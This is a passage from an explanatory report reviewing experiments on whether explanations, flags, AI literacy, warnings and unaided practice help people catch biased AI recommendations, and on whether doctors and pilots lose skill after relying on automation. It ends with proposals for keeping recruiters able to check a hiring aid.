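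Some participants also saw a chart of how much each fact had influenced the prediction. The chart helped them recognise that the AI was unfair when it included gender, but not when it included the university. In both cases, people with the chart accepted fewer women than people without it. Some took their view of the colleges from the chart. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", while participants without charts tended to rely on their own ideas about which universities were good. The charts also made decisions more accurate, but the researchers had constructed the data so that women repaid late more often, which made decisions biased against women more likely to count as correct.

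Before a second batch, the researchers told participants that the AI had failed the four-fifths rule. They also told some of the participants who saw universities which universities were associated with women. Participants who had this information and the charts accepted more women than before, including more who were likely to repay late, so their threshold had moved. The same information made participants without charts rate the AI as less fair. These participants also accepted more applicants who were likely to repay late, but the ratio between women's and men's acceptance rates did not change significantly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these participants knew about the bias in general but could not tell which predictions it had affected.

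People given both the charts and the disclosure made decisions no fairer than people given neither, so the disclosure mainly undid the harm from the charts. It gave laypeople knowledge they lacked, but somebody first had to discover that the university was a proxy.

### Explanations for professionals

Checkers who know the work might get more out of an explanation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from models with a deliberate bias. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the chest X-ray that the AI had relied on. Their accuracy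 was as follows:

| AI predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

With the biased models, heatmaps improved accuracy by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could be anything from a small loss to a gain of about seven points, so heatmaps may help a little, but not nearly enough to make up for the bias.

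One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, as Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Recognising the bias from these heatmaps took both medical expertise and AI literacy. A clinician would know that low bone density does not cause pneumonia, but would also have to work out that the model was using it as a sign of age, which takes some knowledge of how such models go wrong.

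Other results on visual explanations are similar. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Maps of the AI's attention raised it only to 88.5%, a further gain that could be chance. Neither highlighted words nor coloured bars helped students reject wrong advice in Cecil and colleagues' recruiting experiments.

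Written reasons may work better when the advice is sound. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with laypeople on decisions about tutoring. When the AI was right, written reasoning made participants less likely to go wrong, while highlighting made no notable difference. Tutors rejected correct advice more often than laypeople when they saw only the AI's answer, but not when they also saw written reasoning. These results alone do not show that participants became better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, because people who had become more willing to accept any advice would show the same improvement.

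### Flags instead of instructions

Employers can also change how forcefully the aid presents its advice. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 laypeople read summaries of eight calls to an imaginary crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, which they were told to do only if they thought he might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as Black or white, and whether it identified him as Muslim.

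Some participants had no AI. Others had an unbiased AI, or a biased one that suggested the police much more often for Black and Muslim men. The AI either told participants what to do or merely flagged a risk of violence. The table shows how much its suggestion multiplied the odds that participants called the police, where 1 means no effect:

| Participants | Instruction, unbiased AI | Instruction, biased AI | Flag, unbiased AI | Flag, biased AI |
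|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87* |
| Laypeople | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18* | 0.99* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from 1.

Without an AI, neither clinicians nor laypeople showed a detectable bias. With instructions from the biased AI, the odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for Black men as for white men in both groups, so clinical expertise gave no clear protection. If participants called the police for 30% of the white men, for example, they would call them for about 40% of the Black men. When the same AI gave flags instead of instructions, the racial and religious gaps were no longer detectable.

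When laypeople made the decisions, flags protected callers mainly because the laypeople ignored them. The unbiased AI's flags had no detectable effect on laypeople either, so switching the AI off would have worked as well. Clinicians followed the unbiased flags and ignored the biased ones. The difference between those two responses falls just short of statistical significance, by a rough calculation from the published margins of error, so it only weakly suggests that clinicians were more sensitive to bias. Adam and colleagues also point out that the biased AI suggested calling the police more often overall, so clinicians may have reacted to the number of flags without recognising any bias.

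Leaving the decision to someone else does not make a flag neutral. *Owning Decisions* argues that descriptive systems can still favour certain goals and values over others. The Swiss caseworkers saw only a predicted length of unemployment, with no recommendation, but the prediction still changed whom they called back for a second meeting.

### What AI literacy adds

An employer can teach AI literacy much faster than it can produce an experienced recruiter. *The Effects of Judge’s AI Literacy and Bias Blind Spot* (Heimbach, Ruthsatz and Mueller, 2025) reports a pilot experiment in which participants acted as HR managers and decided on promotions with help from a biased or an unbiased algorithm. Those with higher AI literacy relied less on the biased advice. If they relied on sound advice as much as everyone else, this would mean they were better at telling the two apart, but a general distrust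 of algorithms would also reduce reliance on biased advice. The researchers did not assign participants to be more or less literate, so another difference between them, such as education, may explain the result.

The pilot also measured bias blind spot, the tendency to think oneself less biased than others. Participants with a stronger blind spot followed biased advice more often, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

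*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* studied wrong advice rather than discriminatory advice. Programmers received coding suggestions from an AI, some of them faulty because the AI had not been given the data file and guessed its column names. Programmers with higher AI literacy took less of the bad advice and, to a smaller extent, less of the good advice. This suggests that they were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, and also more willing to reject advice in general. All the participants could program, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI literacy helps people who lack domain knowledge.

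Domain knowledge itself matters. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), undergraduates who knew more about programming relied on an AI more appropriately. The correlation was 0.37, so programming knowledge accounted for about 14% of the variation in how appropriately students relied on the AI.

Learning about AI can also make people trust it more. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* cites a 2023 experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which people who read about AI delegated 14.1 percentage points more decisions to it. The AI was usually helpful, so delegating more improved their results. A course that mainly describes what AI does well could also lead recruiters to delegate more decisions to an aid that discriminates.

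### Warnings, lessons and practice

The simplest measure is to tell people to be careful. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) asked participants to classify images with advice from a simulated AI that became less reliable for part of the experiment. Participants who were told to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice did worse than those who were not.

A general warning doesn't identify which advice is wrong, so it may only make people more willing to reject advice of any kind. More specific warnings have not clearly done better. When the Joint Research Centre told professionals that their decision aid favoured men and Germans, they followed it as readily as others followed the fair aid. Taking an implicit bias test before screening applicants had at most a small and uncertain effect.

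A short lesson can backfire in a similar way. According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, high-school students who had a brief lesson meant to reduce their acceptance of wrong ChatGPT answers still accepted as many as untrained students did. They also rejected more correct answers, so they were worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

Practice on recommendations with known errors should in principle work better, because trainees would learn which advice was wrong and why, but none of these experiments tested that. Dell'Acqua told all his recruiters whether their first 12 decisions were right, so his results cannot show how much the feedback helped. Seeing outcomes is not enough by itself, since the doctors who treated 60 imaginary patients saw every result and still trusted meaningless labels.

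An employer could build such exercises from real applications, but someone would have to decide which recommendations were discriminatory, and spotting a hidden proxy requires knowledge of the job. Trainees might also learn to recognise only the examples they had practised on.

### Forming an opinion first

Green suggests having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's recommendation. Vicente and Matute tested a related idea in their third experiment. In it, 197 people did the same cell-colour task as the psychology students. About half first classified 40 images alone, then 40 more with an AI that was always wrong about one type of image.

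Working alone first did not protect them. They misclassified 7% of the critical images on their own and 37% once they had the AI's advice, the same rate as people who had used the AI from the start. Their results without the AI show that they had the skill to classify the images correctly. Most people had also noticed that the AI was fallible, since 81% of all participants said they had detected mistakes in its advice.

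Participants who began with the AI still misclassified 33% of the critical images when they later worked alone. When the two colours were equally common, and so neither answer was right, they also leaned towards the AI's earlier mistake more than people who had not yet used it. Checkers who have used an AI for some time may therefore repeat its bias even when they form an opinion before seeing its recommendation.

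The experiment separated aided and unaided work into blocks. Recording an opinion on each case first is a stronger measure, because the checker must then contradict their own answer to follow the aid. The eardrum experiment came closer to this, and participants still abandoned more than half of their correct diagnoses when the AI contradicted them. But the photographs came back in a different order, so participants may not have remembered their first answers. Schoeffer and colleagues cite more encouraging work by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) on features that make people think before accepting advice, such as asking for a decision before the recommendation appears.

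Recording opinions also lets an employer measure the aid's influence. Psychologists who study advice use this ratio:

weight of advice = (final score − first score) ÷ (advised score − first score)

If a recruiter first gives an applicant 70 points, the aid suggests 40 and the recruiter settles on 55, the recruiter has moved halfway to the aid's score, so the weight is 0.5. If recruiters gave the aid's low scores an average weight of 0.6 for women and 0.3 for men, the firm would have evidence of selective adherence, even without any formal overrides.

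This procedure can protect a good judgement only if the person is already able to make one. A newcomer who doesn't know what makes a good applicant will only record a guess, and has little reason to keep it when the aid recommends something else.

### When a lower threshold might be enough

The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Effect on checking | Without domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
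| Showing that gender influenced the advice | Can lower the threshold for stereotyped advice; no clear gain in sensitivity | Helps people notice open discrimination, not always correct it |
| Showing job-related reasons | No clear gain in sensitivity; can make a proxy look fair | Does not reveal proxies |
| Disclosing a proxy, with explanations | Lowers the threshold for accepting the affected group | Works partly, once somebody has found the proxy |
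| Flags instead of instructions | Weaken the aid's influence; may raise clinicians' sensitivity | Laypeople ignored sound flags too |
| AI literacy | Some sign of greater sensitivity, with a lower threshold | Unclear |
| General warnings and short lessons | More suspicion or worse decisions | No benefit found |
| Practice with known errors | Untested here | Needs an expert to set the answers |
| Recording an opinion first | May preserve existing sensitivity; evidence is mixed | Leaves a newcomer with a guess |

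An employer who knows that an aid marks women down might simply lower the threshold for them. Suppose that the aid recommends 30 of 100 women and would have recommended 40 at the men's rate. If recruiters overturn ten of its 70 rejections at random, the gap closes. But only about one or two of those ten women would be among the ten who were rejected because of the bias. The rest of that group would still be rejected, and the firm would have interviewed eight or nine other women chosen by chance. To pick out the right ten, a recruiter has to be able to judge the applicants. Lowering the threshold only for women may also be unlawful, because it treats applicants differently by sex.

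## Whether checking skill survives routine use of the aid

A recruiter who can spot wrongly rejected applicants today may be unable to do so after several years of using a decision aid. But lost skill is only one possible reason why a firm's checkers might start to miss more discriminatory recommendations. Some may never have had the skill, because they learned the job with the aid already in place. Others may still have it but not use it, because they are rushed or have come to assume that the aid is right.

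The results at work can look the same in all of these cases. Suppose three recruiters each catch 10 of every 20 discriminatory recommendations in daily work, and overturn equally few sound ones. An unhurried test with planted recommendations could tell them apart:

| Recruiter | Caught on a test before using the aid | Caught on a similar test now | Caught in daily work now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has lost the skill | 16 | 10 | 10 |
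| Never acquired it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Has it but does not apply it | 16 | 16 | 10 |

Practice should help a recruiter who has lost the skill of checking recommendations, but it would do little for one who still has the skill and needs more time or a better reason to look closely. Researchers rarely have all the measurements needed to tell these cases apart. The best evidence comes from studies of doctors and pilots working without their usual automation. These studies mostly measure whether people can still do the work themselves, an ability that checkers need to form an independent opinion.

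### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

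Before the software was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done on days when the software was off. The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true fall could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 points. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, but these were too rare for a precise comparison.

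Patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the software arrived, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall in detection. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, doing 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may have found less because they had less time or were more tired.

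The detection rate may also have fallen because the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Age explains little of the fall. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so a six-point fall in the overall rate would require the share of older patients to drop by about 29 percentage points. The median age fell only from 62 to 59, and the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination, so they could not fully adjust for differences in risk.

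On days when the software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the original 28.4%. This difference is not statistically significant. If it is real, the patients or the workload may have changed on all days, or doctors may have become less attentive with or without the software.

### Lost skill or less effort

Even if the software caused the whole decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with 27 years' experience could lose it in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues call the effect deskilling, but they explain it by saying that doctors used to the software become less motivated, focused and responsible without it. That describes people who have a skill but do not apply it. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which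 might have shown a drop in effort.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation, in a letter to the journal under the same title. Doctors who can rely on software to spot growths may search less and focus more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this becomes unsafe if the hospital does not preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. Three of the original researchers replied to this and other letters, describing their work as generating hypotheses and calling for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

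Medicine has little other direct evidence. Sánchez bases his main findings on nine studies, and only the Polish one measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI.

### After the software was gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had detection software, while they used it and after they gave it up. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, these are the shares in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

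| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards. Among the experienced endoscopists, three found more than before and three found less. A moderate loss is still possible, because the margin of error for this group allows a fall from 28% to about 23%.

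Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. But the experienced endoscopists each did about 170 unaided examinations in the last phase of the study, which gave them practice. A doctor who was rusty for the first 20 and then recovered would barely have affected the average. An employer who relies on staff to cope when an aid suddenly fails needs to know how they perform in those first 20 cases.

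*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also found no decline in adenoma detection without the software. The study analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at one centre, which had the software in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas from the start continued to improve. However, ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a loss of skill, and the study had no group of doctors who never used the software.

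### What airline pilots kept

Pilots have worked with extensive automation for much longer than endoscopists. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. Only two said they at least sometimes practised flying with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, which shows the pilot how to steer.

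The 16 pilots could still steer, leaving their assigned course in only 1 of 48 opportunities when they flew an arrival without either system. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they used older radio navigation instead of the flight computer, seven misjudged when to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error. All of them had learned this kind of navigation in their early training, but none still practised it.

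The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of the fault. This is the part of the experiment most like checking a decision aid, since the pilots had to recognise that a display was wrong and stop following it:

| Faulty reading | Said something was wrong | Looked at other instruments | Identified the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
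| Altitude | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Heading | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| Airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

Nearly all the pilots noticed a problem, but many did not compare the suspect reading with a working instrument in time. During the airspeed fault, no working instrument was available for comparison. Pilots who said they sometimes practised such problems in regular training did no better, perhaps because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures.

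The experiment cannot show how much of this ability the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before they began using automation. Some may still have had the ability but not applied it. Pilots whose minds wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors. Inattention during the test could have caused the errors, or pilots who habitually let the computer navigate may have lost some of their skill.

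Casner and colleagues cite evidence of skill loss from a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan instruments and handle the controls well, but they were significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position. Screening applications requires judgement and no hand-eye coordination, so it may be closer to the skills that faded. However, those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas recruiters with an aid still read some applications.

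### Long experience without recent practice

Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared two groups from the same airline. Long-haul captains had far more experience, but short-haul first officers, who are junior to captains, had landed more often in recent weeks. Each pilot had to land by hand after the autopilot failed:

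| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pilots | 27 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Strayed beyond the licensing limits | 7 (25.9%) | 2 (6.7%) |

There were only nine failures in all, so the difference in the last row could be due to chance. But the captains also flew less precisely, with typical deviations more than twice as large, and that difference was clear. Recent practice may not fully explain it, because the captains were also 20 years older, flew a much heavier aircraft and had spent their latest simulator sessions on decision-making instead of manual flying.

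A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), tested 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from both fleets. Recent flying practice predicted precision better than total flying hours, hours on that type of aircraft or time since flight school. These results fit with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only large deviations, such as being 300 feet from the assigned altitude. A pilot can become less precise without making errors of that size.

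Years in the job may therefore overstate how well someone can check an aid now. A recruiter with 12 years' experience who has used an aid for the last five has at most seven years of unaided practice, none of it recent. An employer who picks checkers by seniority may pick the people who assess the fewest applications themselves, especially if senior recruiters spend most of their time managing others. The pilot studies measured how precisely people steer, so applying the same pattern to recruiting judgement is an inference. To support it, Gan and Gan cite research that found that people who stop practising lose skill faster in cognitive tasks than in physical ones.

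People may not notice that their skill has declined. Haslbeck and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Gillen, in which pilots rated their manual flying more highly than their simulator performance justified. Asking experienced recruiters whether they could still manage without the aid would be a poor substitute for testing them.

### Learning the job with the aid in place

Someone who starts work after the aid is introduced has no earlier skill to lose. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use AI agents for a task may never develop the foundations of expertise in it, which they need to take over when the system fails. They add that experts also tend to rely too much on AI just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer works in a new language. A recruiter who moves from hiring accountants to hiring engineers could over-rely on AI in the same way.

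Gan and Gan cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI assistance affected how well people learned a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. The effect depended on how they used the assistance, so people with an aid do not necessarily learn less. Because the experiment studied how people acquire a skill, it provides little evidence about whether practised workers lose one.

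The software helped the less experienced endoscopists in Norway find more polyps while it was on. In the final phase, about 17 months after the first, their unaided detection was almost the same as at the start, after adjusting for differences between endoscopists. They may already have learned most of what they were going to learn, or the software may have slowed their learning. A comparison with trainees who never had the software would help to distinguish these explanations, but the study didn't include one, and three of these seven endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

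### The gap in hiring, lending and casework

None of these studies followed recruiters, loan officers or caseworkers. Researchers have studied such staff in Allegheny County, Sweden and China while they were using an aid, but did not test them again with the aid switched off. Those studies show how well the staff worked with the aid, but not whether their own judgement was getting better or worse.

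A lender that introduces an aid branch by branch could fill part of this gap. Loan officers would assess old applications without the aid's recommendations, both before their branch got the aid and every few months afterwards. Branches still waiting for the aid would show how much performance changed for other reasons, such as a busy winter. Gan and Gan propose a similar approach that links repeated tests to records of which tasks people still do themselves. To test whether officers can detect discrimination, the lender would also need to include recommendations with known faults, because an officer can judge credit risk well and still miss a proxy for a protected characteristic.

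### Rules that require practice

Some industries require regular practice without waiting for evidence that a particular person's skill has faded. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who keep an active licence only by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in that role each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also practise specified emergencies and pass an operating test every year. Airline pilots may fly a type of aircraft only if they have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type in the past 90 days.

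A minimum amount of practice does not guarantee skill. The long-haul captains averaged 3.4 landings in 30 days, or about ten in 90, which is three times the American minimum. Yet a quarter of them exceeded the licensing limits when they had to land by hand. The reactor rules are stronger in this respect because they also require a test.

Regulators also need to know whether people practise the right skill. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, a government auditor found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots kept up this skill and could not easily tell how often they flew by hand. Monitoring can also discourage practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying manually so as not to trigger alerts in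 the system that records flight data. Job-centre staff in Poland had a similar reason not to change the algorithm's answer, because their system recorded every profile they changed.

### What a rule for recruiters might look like

The reactor operators' minimum of 56 hours a quarter is about 11% of full-time hours at 40 hours a week. A recruiter who used the aid every day would easily meet a minimum for hours in the job without ever assessing an applicant unaided, so a useful rule would have to count unaided assessments.

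Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and measure performance separately with and without it. In recruitment, the software could hide its recommendation for one application in ten until the recruiter had recorded a score and a reason. The recruiter would then see the recommendation before making the final decision, so the applicant would keep any benefit the aid might offer. A loan officer could do the same with a proposed loan amount and interest rate.

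Regularly assessing applicants without the aid would keep recruiters in practice at judging them, but a recruiter who has always marked down part-time work could go on doing so in every unaided assessment. The employer would also need test cases with known answers, including some with proxies for protected characteristics that the recruiters had not seen before.

Testing each recruiter precisely would take about 80 discriminatory recommendations per round, along with sound ones to measure false alarms. That number would give an employer an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share caught from 80% to 60%, at the 5% significance level. Eight recruiters could take ten each, which would show whether the office as a whole was slipping but not which recruiter needed help. The employer could then compare the test results with daily work. If recruiters did well on the test but still let discriminatory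 recommendations through on the job, more practice would probably not help, and the employer should look at their workload and at what happens to people who override the aid.
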